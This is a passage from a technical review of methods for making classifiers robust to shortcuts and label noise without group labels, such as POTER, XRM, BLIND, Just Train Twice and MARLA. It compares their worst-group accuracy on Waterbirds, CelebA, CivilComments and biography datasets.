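Oh and colleagues also tried naturally noisy data for predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein. On one dataset, repeating the examples with the largest losses raised the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 1.20. END instead lowered it to 0.79, although that improvement is within the variation between runs.

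### Weighting by comparison with trusted examples

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, uses a reference set instead of a first model's errors. The reference set has trusted task labels and group labels, and is chosen to contain the mix of groups that the training set lacks. Each training example starts with an equal amount of mass, and each reference example has room for a fixed amount. POTER moves all the mass from the training examples to the reference examples in the way that minimizes the total of mass times squared distance, where the distance is between the two examples' vectors in a pretrained network. This is called an optimal transport problem.

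The solution gives each training example a number f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more mass. The weight is

$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. POTER does this separately for each recorded class. A nurse on record as a surgeon is therefore compared with the reference surgeons, and since her biography is about nursing, it lies far from theirs and gets a low weight.

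Weighting training images by distance alone works less well. When Jo and colleagues based the weights on distances to the five nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.7%, against 90.9% for POTER. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, and plain distances give them all a high weight. The transport problem limits the total weight they can share.

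The next table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of POTER, END and a method from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections* under random noise. That method corrects each example's label using the labels of its nearest neighbours, then retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, none added | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, none added | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
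| END | 82.8 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| Neighbour-based correction | 91.0 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

Jo and colleagues also tested wrong labels confined to minority groups. On Waterbirds, as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, the neighbour-based method fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. At 60%, most of a waterbird's neighbours from its own group have the wrong label, so the neighbour-based correction spreads the errors.

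Noise like this could arise if annotators rely on the shortcut themselves, for instance by assuming that a woman who works in an operating room is a nurse. It would also affect an error set differently from random noise. If a female surgeon is recorded as a nurse, her label matches the pronoun model's prediction, so she never enters the error set. The set could then look clean even though most of the people it should contain are missing.

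POTER's robustness depends on a reference set of images labeled as bias-conflicting. In its standard form on Waterbirds, this set is the 599 bias-conflicting images in the validation set. Using only about 60 of them still gave 89.8%, but someone has to find those 60. Half of the Waterbirds validation images are bias-conflicting. If only 5% were, as in the training set, finding 60 would mean checking about 1,200. In CelebA, only 182 of the 19,867 validation photographs show blond men.

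For the tests with random noise, Jo and colleagues used a different reference set, with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images in each class. On Waterbirds, this uses nearly the whole validation set, and in practice a user wouldn't know which kind of noise to prepare for. A version without group labels, which used the entire validation set as the reference, reached 89.3% with no added noise. This probably depended on the validation set already having balanced backgrounds. With 30% noise in the reference labels, accuracy was still 82.5%.

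Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use trusted examples in another way. Like AFR, their method, GSR, retrains only a network's last layer on a held-out part of the training data, such as 10%. It then estimates how a little more weight on each held-out example would change the loss on a trusted, group-labeled target set:

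$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The two gradients are of the target loss and the example's own loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, and it accounts for how the retrained layer would respond. If I is negative, giving the example more weight would lower the target loss, so GSR increases its weight. GSR repeats the retraining and the weight updates, concentrating on the groups with the highest loss.

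When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabeled minority images received weights close to zero. This test was easier than the one Jo and colleagues ran because the noise affected only the held-out labels. The network had learned its features from the original labels, and the target and validation sets were unchanged.

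### Checking an error set

Without trusted examples, the most direct way to check what an error set contains is to read a random sample. If 50 of 100 sampled biographies have the wrong label, the true share of wrong labels in the error set is probably between 40% and 60%, and repeating the errors many times during training would be risky. Readers can miss mistakes that take expertise to recognize, such as the three landbird species labeled "waterbird" in Waterbirds. They will also miss bias-conflicting examples whose wrong label agrees with the shortcut, unless they read some examples outside the error set.

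A second check is to follow each example through training. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, describe a common score for this, the average margin over T points in training:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(p_t(\text{recorded label}) - \max_{c\,\neq\,\text{recorded label}} p_t(c)\Big)$$

A low or negative score suggests a wrong label. A female surgeon's score should eventually rise above a mislabeled nurse's, because the text supports her label. But both have a margin of −0.8 while the model uses only the pronoun, and their margins may rise together if the model later memorizes both examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that widely used scores of this kind largely reflect the shortcut and are poor measures of how hard the task itself is for each example.

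Training several models from different random starting points shows which errors are consistent. If the models disagree about an example, it may be ambiguous, or one model may have got it wrong by chance. If none of them predicts the recorded label, the label may be wrong, or the models may all have learned the same shortcut.

Held-out predictions come from models that never trained on the example, so the models can't reproduce a wrong label by memorizing it. But these predictions can still make correct labels in rare classes look wrong. Chibane and colleagues tested several detectors on 19 datasets and found that the detectors removed a disproportionate number of examples from rare classes. In a set of text messages, the five labels that one detector ranked as most likely to be wrong were all "spam", the rarer class, and three of them were correct.

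Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, removed this imbalance between classes. It also led to better classifiers after filtering out the suspicious examples. A few dozen held-out examples were enough for it to start helping.

However, calibration may not protect groups within a class. The pronoun model is already perfectly calibrated, since it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but it gives every female surgeon's correct label a probability of 0.1. Held-out predictions can also miss systematic labeling errors. If every image of a species has the same wrong label, a model can learn that label and predict it for new images.

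Comparing two models' predictions may separate wrong labels from errors caused by a shortcut. The first would be the briefly trained model that supplied the error set, and the second a stronger model tested on examples it was not trained on. Suppose a woman's biography is labeled "surgeon". If the first model predicts "nurse" and the second predicts "surgeon", the label is probably right and the shortcut probably caused the error. If both predict "nurse", the label may be wrong, or the second model may also rely on the pronoun, and someone has to read the biography to find out.

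## Choosing settings and checking the result without group labels

Most methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings, such as how long to train the first model and how much weight to give the examples it gets wrong. When researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure did worse on the hardest groups than ordinary training. Some newer methods choose their settings with groups inferred from a model's mistakes, and the best of them matches training with real group labels on standard benchmarks. But these methods assume that the feature a model learns most easily is the shortcut, which researchers can't confirm from the training data. Someone still has to label a sample of people by group to find out whether the finished model treats groups differently.

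### What happens when average accuracy decides

Suppose a developer compares two models on held-out biographies in which pronoun and occupation are linked as they were in the thousand training biographies. One model uses only the pronoun and classifies 90% of the biographies correctly, but gets every male nurse and female surgeon wrong. The other uses the rest of the text and classifies 88% of each group correctly. A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the pronoun model, which scores two points higher.

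Liu and colleagues tuned three methods in both ways to measure how much this matters. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average accuracy | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
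| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Every result from tuning on average accuracy is below that of ordinary training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. However, ordinary training had an advantage because its settings were tuned on the worst group. Tuning on average accuracy typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and more epochs, conditions in which a large network fits every example and the example weights lose their effect.

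*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar loss across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Without group labels for tuning, mean worst-group accuracy falls from 76.2% to 58.9% for Just Train Twice and from 68.9% to 56.9% for Learning from Failure. Both results are below the 63.9% that ordinary training reaches when tuned without group labels. The losses on single datasets differ from those Liu and colleagues found, so they probably depend on the details of the search for settings. For example, Just Train Twice keeps 71.2% on Waterbirds in the XRM paper.

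### How many labeled examples are enough

Tuning takes far fewer group labels than training with them. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning of Just Train Twice with smaller validation sets:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| all | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| one fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| one tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| one twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

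One tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, and one twentieth of the CelebA set is 993 photographs. (The table's caption attributes the drop at one twentieth to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.) A random twentieth of the CelebA set would contain only about nine blond men, so a single photograph would change the accuracy measured for that group by about 11 points. The smallest set gave the best CelebA result, which suggests that luck played some part.

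The Waterbirds figures are also optimistic because half of the validation images are bias-conflicting. A sample of 119 images with the same mix as the training set would include about six bias-conflicting ones, of which perhaps one would be a waterbird on land.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* examined this harder case. Most of its datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each minority group. Average accuracy did not show whether a model relied on a shortcut. On images of squares where background brightness was the shortcut, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 97.5% on the validation set but 1.8% on its worst test group.

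Group labels were of limited help because accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy on the group is 50% has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100% and an equal chance of scoring 0%. The researchers chose models by their mean accuracy over four groups, so one minority image could change the score by 12.5 percentage points.

Some of their results were the opposite of what one would expect. In one experiment, where the task was to recognize smiling faces and the shortcut was a watermark's opacity, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels but 40.8% with labels that the researchers assigned by marking clusters by hand on a plot of how the model reached its answers. Only 20% of the images they put in one minority group belonged there. The researchers think such reversals most likely come from the tiny validation groups,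 which made model selection "inherently unreliable". They didn't test Just Train Twice or BLIND, but any method tuned on two people per group would face the same problem.

### If the labels exist, they can also train the model

Pezeshki and colleagues object that needing a validation set with group labels defeats the purpose of finding groups automatically. Anyone who has such a set can use deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer of an ordinarily trained network on that set with equal weight for each group.

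*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results that support the objection. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy is 83.8% for deep feature reweighting. It is 79.0% for Just Train Twice and 80.4% for AFR, which both use validation group labels only to choose settings.

Their own method also retrains the last layer, but does this before choosing a model. It saves several versions of the network during training, fits a new last layer to each one using the group-labeled validation set, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on that set. They call this repair-aware selection. Choosing by the original predictions could discard a version that has useful features but a badly biased last layer. On Waterbirds, four ways of training the network differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was refitted and by only 1.25 points afterwards.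 On CelebA, choosing among several saved versions gave 89.3%, compared with 86.9% for a single version.

ProME reached a mean of 87.0% on the three datasets, the highest in the comparison. It trains the network itself without group labels, but it depends on them more than Just Train Twice does, because it uses the same group-labeled validation set to fit a new last layer and to score and rank the versions. A last layer tends to do better on the examples used to fit it than on new ones, so those scores are too high to use as an estimate of the final model's accuracy.

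### BLIND's rule: reweight as strongly as accuracy allows

Stronger reweighting tended to reduce both bias and accuracy, so Orgad and Belinkov choose the highest γ and the lowest temperature t that keep at least 95% of the best accuracy achieved with the same encoder. For biographies with BERT, the threshold would be about 82.1%, and BLIND scored 82.6%. BLIND therefore lost almost as much accuracy as the rule allows, and a stricter threshold might have produced a more accurate but less debiased model.

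The rule can be ambiguous, because the pair of settings with the highest γ may not have the lowest t. Suppose both γ = 8 with t = 1 and γ = 16 with t = 8 meet the threshold. Suppose also that, at t = 1, the detector would be 90% confident on each of two examples, but wrong on one and right on the other. The first pair of settings gives the example it gets wrong 43 million times as much weight as the other. The second pair gives it only 81 times as much, despite the higher γ.

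A larger problem is that the rule assumes bias keeps falling as γ rises. Orgad and Belinkov based the rule on bias measurements from the same two tasks they used to evaluate it, and those measurements required group labels. They also used the rule with balanced validation data, and building such data requires knowing the groups.

On ordinary validation data, the rule could reject the better model. In the thousand biographies, the pronoun model's 90% accuracy would set the threshold at 85.5%. A model that ignored the pronoun and was right on 85% of every group would fall below the threshold, even though its worst-group accuracy would be 85%, compared with zero for the pronoun model.

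### Blurring the images of a finished model

Just Train Twice needs group labels partly to decide when to stop training the first model. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* avoids that decision by waiting until training has finished. It then blurs every training image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The idea is that a network classifies most images by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions one by one, so blurring is more likely to change its predictions for the exceptions.

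Each class is then split by whether the prediction for an image changed. A new model trains with equal total weight on each of the four resulting sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the four sets were the true groups.

Based on the published detection rates, about 39 of the 76 flagged waterbirds were on land, as were about 17 of the 1,037 others. Giving the two sets equal weight raises the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 26%. The share of landbirds on water rises from 5% to about 18%. The background still predicts the type of bird, but much less strongly.

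Another possible reason the test works here is that blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the colour of the sea or forest, so a model given a blurred image may rely on the background. If so, the test depends on the shortcut surviving the blur better than the task feature does. It could fail when the shortcut is a small detail, such as the metal token in the hospital X-rays. The method has been tried only on Waterbirds, with one random seed and one blur size, so it is too early to rely on it elsewhere.

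### Inferring groups for validation

A first model's mistakes can supply groups for the validation set as well as weights for the training set. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called unsupervised logit adjustment. Their first model is usually a fixed encoder, trained on images without labels, with a linear layer on top that learns the task. They group the validation examples by true label and the first model's prediction, then measure the main model's accuracy on each group. To choose settings, they score the main model by the mean of these accuracies or, when there are few classes, by the lowest.

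If the first model used only the pronoun, the four combinations would be the four groups in the thousand biographies. For example, the nurses it classified as surgeons would all be men. If it used the rest of the text instead, that combination would contain nurses with unusual biographies, and the score would have little to do with gender.

The method also uses the first model's predictions in training, by adding a correction to the main model's scores:

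$$p(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\big(h_y(x)+\eta\,\log \hat P(y\mid \hat y_B)\big)$$

Here h is the main model's score for class y, ŷ_B is the first model's prediction, and η sets the strength of the correction. Of the people the pronoun model predicts are nurses, 90% are nurses, so with η = 1 and equal scores from the main model, the corrected probability of "nurse" is 0.9. The 450 female nurses contribute a total gradient of 45 toward a higher "nurse" score, and the 50 female surgeons contribute 45 toward a lower one. These cancel, so learning the pronoun wouldn't reduce the main model's training loss. After training, the main model predicts without the correction.

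This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without using group labels at any stage. A closely related method that used group labels for tuning reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

How well the score works depends on the first model. In a search over settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the score's correlation with the true group-balanced accuracy was 0.82 with the usual first model and 0.69 with one trained ordinarily. Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that an ordinarily trained network may fit the training set completely. Its predictions then no longer separate the examples where the shortcut fails from the rest, so the score becomes little more than ordinary accuracy.

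Cross-risk minimization (XRM) prevents memorization from hiding a model's mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues train two networks, each on a random half of the data, and have each one classify the half it doesn't train on. When a network confidently predicts a different label for a held-out example, that prediction may replace the label. With two classes, the probability of a change is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives to its prediction. If one network classifies a held-out female surgeon as a nurse with 90% confidence, her label changes to "nurse" with a probability of 0.8. The other network then trains on the wrong label and relies even more on the pronoun.

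XRM picks the settings for its two networks that leave the most labels changed from the originals at the end of training. In the thousand biographies, two networks that relied fully on the pronoun would change about 100 labels. XRM then puts each example in one of two sets, depending on whether at least one network's prediction differs from the original label. Together with the task labels, these sets define groups for both training and validation, which another method such as Group DRO can use.

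XRM takes about as long as one ordinary training run. With its groups, Group DRO had a mean worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on the four standard datasets, compared with 80.5% with human group labels. But how well XRM's groups work depends on the method that uses them. On CivilComments, cutting all groups to the same size gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.6% with XRM's groups, 71.1% with human labels, and 65.4% with the task labels alone.

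Counting label changes assumes that confident mistakes come from the shortcut. Wrong labels also cause confident mistakes, so noisy data could raise the count. Networks that predicted "nurse" for everyone would change 500 labels and easily have the highest count, although XRM's training loss makes this less likely by giving each class equal weight.

Both methods can also miss biases that the first model's errors don't reveal. If the inferred groups reflect gender but not dialect, neither training nor tuning will correct a dialect bias, and the validation score may still look good.

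An expert's judgements can replace inferred groups. One method in the 2026 reproducibility study edits each image until the model changes its answer, and the expert judges whether the true class changed too. If the edit changed only a watermark, for example, the model was relying on the watermark. The share of edits that changed the true class is the score used to choose a model. This method had the highest mean group accuracy in six of nine tests in which the other methods were given true group labels. However, the study used a model trained on unbiased data in place of the expert. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, a person would have to make 4,000 judgements.

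### Why the data can't identify the shortcut

Imagine 1,000 photographs of two species of mushroom, taken in one forest. Cap colour points to the right species in 90% of them and cap shape in 80%:

| Colour points to | Shape points to | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| the right species | the right species | 720 |
| the right species | the wrong species | 180 |
| the wrong species | the right species | 80 |
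| the wrong species | the wrong species | 20 |

Perhaps shape is a stable trait of each species and colour depends on the soil. In another forest, colour might then be right only 10% of the time, while shape would still be right 80%. Or perhaps colour is the stable trait and shape depends on the weather, in which case colour would stay at 90% and shape might drop to 10%.

The table is the same in both cases, so a training method that has only the photographs and their labels will produce the same classifier. When colour and shape indicate different labels, the classifier's prediction will match one of them, and in one of the two cases it will be the wrong one. More photographs from the same forest wouldn't help, and neither would a validation set taken from them.

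In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, it is impossible to learn which features stay reliable from such data without further assumptions or information. They also gave conditions under which extra information makes it possible. For the mushrooms, photographs from several forests might be enough if each photograph came with its location. If colour's accuracy as a predictor varied between forests while shape's stayed the same, colour would probably be the shortcut.

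Error-based methods assume that the clue the first model learns is the shortcut. Here, that model would probably learn colour, which is the easier and more accurate clue, and misclassify the 100 photographs where colour predicts the wrong label. Giving those photographs more weight helps if colour is the shortcut but does harm if it is the real trait.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with coloured digits. Shape matched the label in 75% of the training images, and colour matched it in 85%. In the test, the feature they designated as the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of images.

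| Feature that stays reliable | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO | Using only the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM gained 34 points when the harder feature was the right one and lost 28 when the easier feature was. The pooled training data had the same statistics in both rows, so someone who knows the task has to decide which case applies. This is simple for nurses and surgeons, because we know that a pronoun doesn't determine a person's job.

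### Checking the finished model

The most direct check is to label a sample of the people on whom the model will be used and compare its accuracy across groups. If the model is right on a share p of n people sampled at random from a group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.8, this gives the following margins, in percentage points:

| Quantity | 50 people in total | 500 people in total |
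|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for one group, with everyone from that group | ±11 | ±3.5 |
| Gap between two groups, with half the people from each | ±22 | ±7 |
| Accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of a random sample | too few people (2 or 3) | ±16 |

With 50 people, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A sample that small is enough to detect the failure of the pronoun model, which gets every female surgeon wrong, but not most of the differences in published experiments. To measure a gap to within 3 points, we would need about 1,370 people in each group, and for a TPR gap they would all have to belong to the same occupation.

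Comparing two models on the same people is more efficient, because only the people on whom the models disagree affect the difference. Sampling each group separately also helps, because finding 50 female surgeons in a random sample from a population like the thousand biographies would mean checking about 1,000 people.

A developer shouldn't use the same people to choose the settings and to do the final check. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% for some group, and the developer tests each one on a different sample of 50 people, the best will score about 90% by luck. Using the same 50 people for every setting reduces this effect, since the scores then rise and fall together, but doesn't remove it. Measured worst-group accuracy, by contrast, tends to come out too low. If a model is right on 80% of each of four groups, and the check includes 50 people from each, the lowest of the four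 scores will be about 74% on average.

Orgad and Belinkov warn that using BLIND might create "a false sense of confidence" about a model's bias. They consider this risk greater than with other debiasing methods because BLIND is meant for use without demographic data, when remaining bias is harder to notice. They advise developers to identify how their system might harm users, choose fairness metrics that match those harms, and collect a small validation set with demographic labels. The choice of labels matters as much as the size of the set, because a sample labeled only by gender can't show that the model fails speakers of a particular dialect.

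## What group labels add, what they cost, and when they can be had

A developer who labels a sample of people by group to check a finished model could also use those labels to train a better one. On the standard benchmarks, a labeled validation set brings most of the benefit of labeling all the training data as well. Developers can also use labels to check whether a model needs correcting, which matters because some error-based methods do serious damage when it doesn't. But labels protect only the groups that someone thought to record, and the law restricts recording some attributes.

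### Methods that use group labels

Group DRO looks for the parameters that make the highest average loss of any group as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues start with equal group weights. During training, they multiply a group's weight by e^{ηL}, where L is the group's current loss and η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

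In the thousand biographies, equal weights for the four groups already make each female surgeon count nine times as much as each female nurse, so the pronoun no longer helps predict the occupation. Suppose the model relies on the pronoun anyway, with a loss of 2.303 on the female surgeons and 0.105 on the female nurses. Ten updates at η = 0.1 then multiply the ratio of the surgeons' weight to the nurses' weight by another factor of nine. If the weights overshoot and the nurses' loss becomes higher, the updates shift weight back toward the nurses.

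Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer on group-balanced data and can work with a small set. With 50 held-out biographies from each of the four groups, it would refit the layer on 200 examples.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) leaves the training alone and removes group information from the finished encoder's vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, takes the direction w that this classifier uses, and subtracts that direction from each vector z:

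$$z' = z - \frac{w^{\top}z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

It then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the step. RLACE has the same goal but uses a minimax game to find the directions whose removal makes the best linear classifier as inaccurate as possible. Both methods target linear information, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the group.

FairBatch adjusts how many examples of each group go into a training batch, depending on which group currently does worse on a chosen fairness measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried scrubbing, which deletes gendered words. Scrubbing doesn't need a label for every person, but someone has to know that gender is the problem and write the list of words.

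### How much each level of labeling adds

Recent papers make it possible to compare methods, two of them new, by the labels they need. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, which weights held-out examples much as AFR does. MARLA then finds the few directions in which the weighted examples' vectors vary most and corrects the class scores only along those directions, instead of refitting the whole last layer. This restriction seems to matter, because MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, while refitting the whole layer reached 82.0%.

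*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents neural classification trees (NCT), which use the model's mistakes to determine its structure. After a first round of training, each class gets an easy branch for the examples the model classified correctly and a hard branch for the others. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the easy branch received 92% of the landbirds on land. At test time, the branch with the highest score determines the class, so it also indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class.

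The table also includes two methods that use group labels. SSA uses a validation set with group labels to predict the group of every training example, then runs Group DRO with the predicted groups. PDE starts training on a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Figures |
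|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | rerun |
| none | class-balanced last layer | 76.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 | rerun |
| none | Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | rerun |
| none | MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | new |
| none | NCT | 88.0 | 86.1 | – | new |
| choosing settings | Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | copied |
| choosing settings | AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | copied |
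| choosing settings | MARLA | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | new |
| validation set, also in fitting | DFR | 92.1 | 86.9 | – | copied |
| validation set, also in fitting | SSA | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 | mostly copied |
| validation set, also in fitting | POTER | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 | new |
| training and validation sets | Group DRO | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 | mostly copied |
| training and validation sets | DFR on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 58.0 | mostly copied |
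| training and validation sets | PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 71.5 | mostly copied |

The figures for NCT and the first DFR row come from Garg and colleagues. Those for SSA, POTER and the last three rows come from Jo and colleagues. They took the results for competing methods from the original papers where they could, and otherwise from two later papers or their own runs. The remaining figures come from Gourabathina and colleagues.

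Group labels for the training data add almost nothing once the validation set has them. The best results with validation labels are 92.1%, 90.4% and 72.9% on the three datasets, and the best with training labels are 90.6%, 91.0% and 71.5%. How a method uses its labels matters more. On CelebA, DFR scores 86.9% when it refits the last layer on validation photographs and 80.7% when it refits on training photographs, probably because the network has already fitted the training photographs and they no longer show where it fails.

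Group labels also help most on CelebA. Just Train Twice, AFR and MARLA, which use the labels only to choose settings, reach 81–85%, while four of the methods that use them more directly reach 89–91%. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that a model's mistakes can't separate the few blond men from the much more numerous blond women. On CivilComments, where most of the difficulty comes from the rarity of toxic comments, the level of labeling makes little difference.

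MARLA loses only 0.6 to 2.2 points without any group labels, when settings are selected by accuracy on the class with lower accuracy. This rule works unusually well on Waterbirds because half of the validation images are bias-conflicting, so a model that relies on the background does badly on both classes. CelebA is a harder test because only 6% of the blond people in its validation set are men, but MARLA still reached 82.8% there.

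Some of these differences are smaller than the gaps between papers' scores for the same method. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues list 83.8%, while the other two papers list 86.7%. Reruns can also understate how well a competing method performs. When Gourabathina and colleagues reran GSR, which uses group-labeled validation examples, it scored 39.6% on CelebA, far below ordinary training. That looks more like a problem with the rerun than with the method.

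Average accuracies are even harder to compare. Ordinary training on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of 84.1% in one paper and 97.3% in another, probably because the second paper's average weights each group by its share of the training data.

### Labels show when to leave a model alone

The benchmarks all contain a known problem, but Gourabathina and colleagues also used GRACE, a registry of hospital patients with acute coronary syndrome, where ordinary training already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. When settings were chosen without group labels, Just Train Twice lowered this to 67.2% and AFR lowered it to 52.7%. Using group labels to choose settings raised these figures to 90.2% and 87.6%, still below ordinary training.

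A developer without group labels would have no direct way to notice. The drop in average accuracy, from 95.1% to 74.7% for Just Train Twice and 58.5% for AFR, would be a warning in this case. But developers who use these methods expect to lose some accuracy, so they might dismiss a smaller drop as a normal effect of making the model fairer. Group labels for a few hundred patients could have shown that the original model had no large gap to close.

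### Simple balancing as a rival

Much of what complicated methods achieve may come from balancing the data. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) tested four baselines that balance either the classes or the groups in the training data, either by discarding examples or by sampling the rarer ones more often. These baselines matched far more elaborate methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. The researchers concluded that group labels matter much more for choosing a model than for training it.

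*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods helped with some kinds of imbalance, including shortcuts, but not with others. Choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels, and MARLA's rule for choosing settings comes from this paper.

Gourabathina and colleagues found similar results in their reruns. Refitting the last layer with balanced classes, which needs no group labels, beat Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Class balancing had the largest effect on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.3%. MARLA's worst-group accuracy there was only slightly higher, at 75.3%. Class balancing didn't help on MultiNLI, whose three classes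 are about equally common.

Given these results, when classes are unequal in size, it is more useful to compare an error-based method with a class-balanced model, because beating ordinary training isn't enough evidence for the method.

### BLIND's rivals on tweets and biographies

Orgad and Belinkov compared BLIND with the label-using methods on both of their tasks. On tweets, BERT gave these results, where the precision gap is the difference between dialects in how often a given prediction is right, added up over the two classes:

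| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Precision gap | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.779 | 0.267 | 0.189 | 0.045 |
| INLP | 0.756 | 0.196 | 0.144 | 0.022 |
| RLACE | 0.735 | 0.142 | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| FairBatch | 0.761 | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.019 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.767 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.016 |
| demographics detector | 0.762 | 0.124 | 0.233 | 0.000 |
| BLIND | 0.761 | 0.240 | 0.190 | 0.030 |

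All five rival methods had smaller TPR gaps than BLIND, and the demographics detector had the smallest. But the demographics detector also had the largest precision gap, because it left a difference in accuracy between the dialects. This difference was about 12 points in the published averages, almost the same as with ordinary training. With both dialects getting each label equally often, the whole difference in accuracy shows up as a difference in precision.

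INLP had the smallest TPR gap on tweets with DeBERTa (0.086), but probably only because some runs did little better than guessing. Its accuracy was 63.3%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across seeds.

On biographies the order is different. These are again BERT's results:

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation with share of women | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.864 | 0.136 | 0.809 | 1.559 |
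| INLP | 0.853 | 0.131 | 0.782 | 1.216 |
| RLACE | 0.866 | 0.131 | 0.809 | 1.413 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.846 | 0.136 | 0.761 | 1.417 |
| scrubbing | 0.863 | 0.123 | 0.704 | 0.901 |
| demographics detector | 0.834 | 0.122 | 0.602 | 0.709 |
| demographics detector with scrubbing | 0.830 | 0.111 | 0.569 | 0.584 |
| BLIND | 0.826 | 0.137 | 0.694 | 1.097 |
| BLIND with scrubbing | 0.844 | 0.132 | 0.664 | 1.070 |

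RLACE had the second-best TPR gap on tweets but achieved little here. Orgad and Belinkov note that the papers introducing INLP and RLACE reported larger improvements, but measured them on test sets that kept the imbalance between men and women.

Scrubbing, which deletes a list of words, did better than BLIND on most measures. With BERT, scrubbing barely reduced accuracy, while BLIND reduced it by nearly four points. Scrubbing also had the smaller TPR gap and the better sufficiency score, and BLIND was ahead only on correlation, by 0.01. Adding BLIND to scrubbing improved the correlation but made the other two bias measures worse. With DeBERTa, BLIND's advantage in correlation was larger (0.638 against 0.729), but scrubbing still did better on the TPR gap, sufficiency and accuracy. A developer who already knows that gender is the problem therefore has little reason to start with BLIND. BLIND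 may do better on biases that nobody has thought of, but these experiments don't measure that.

### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

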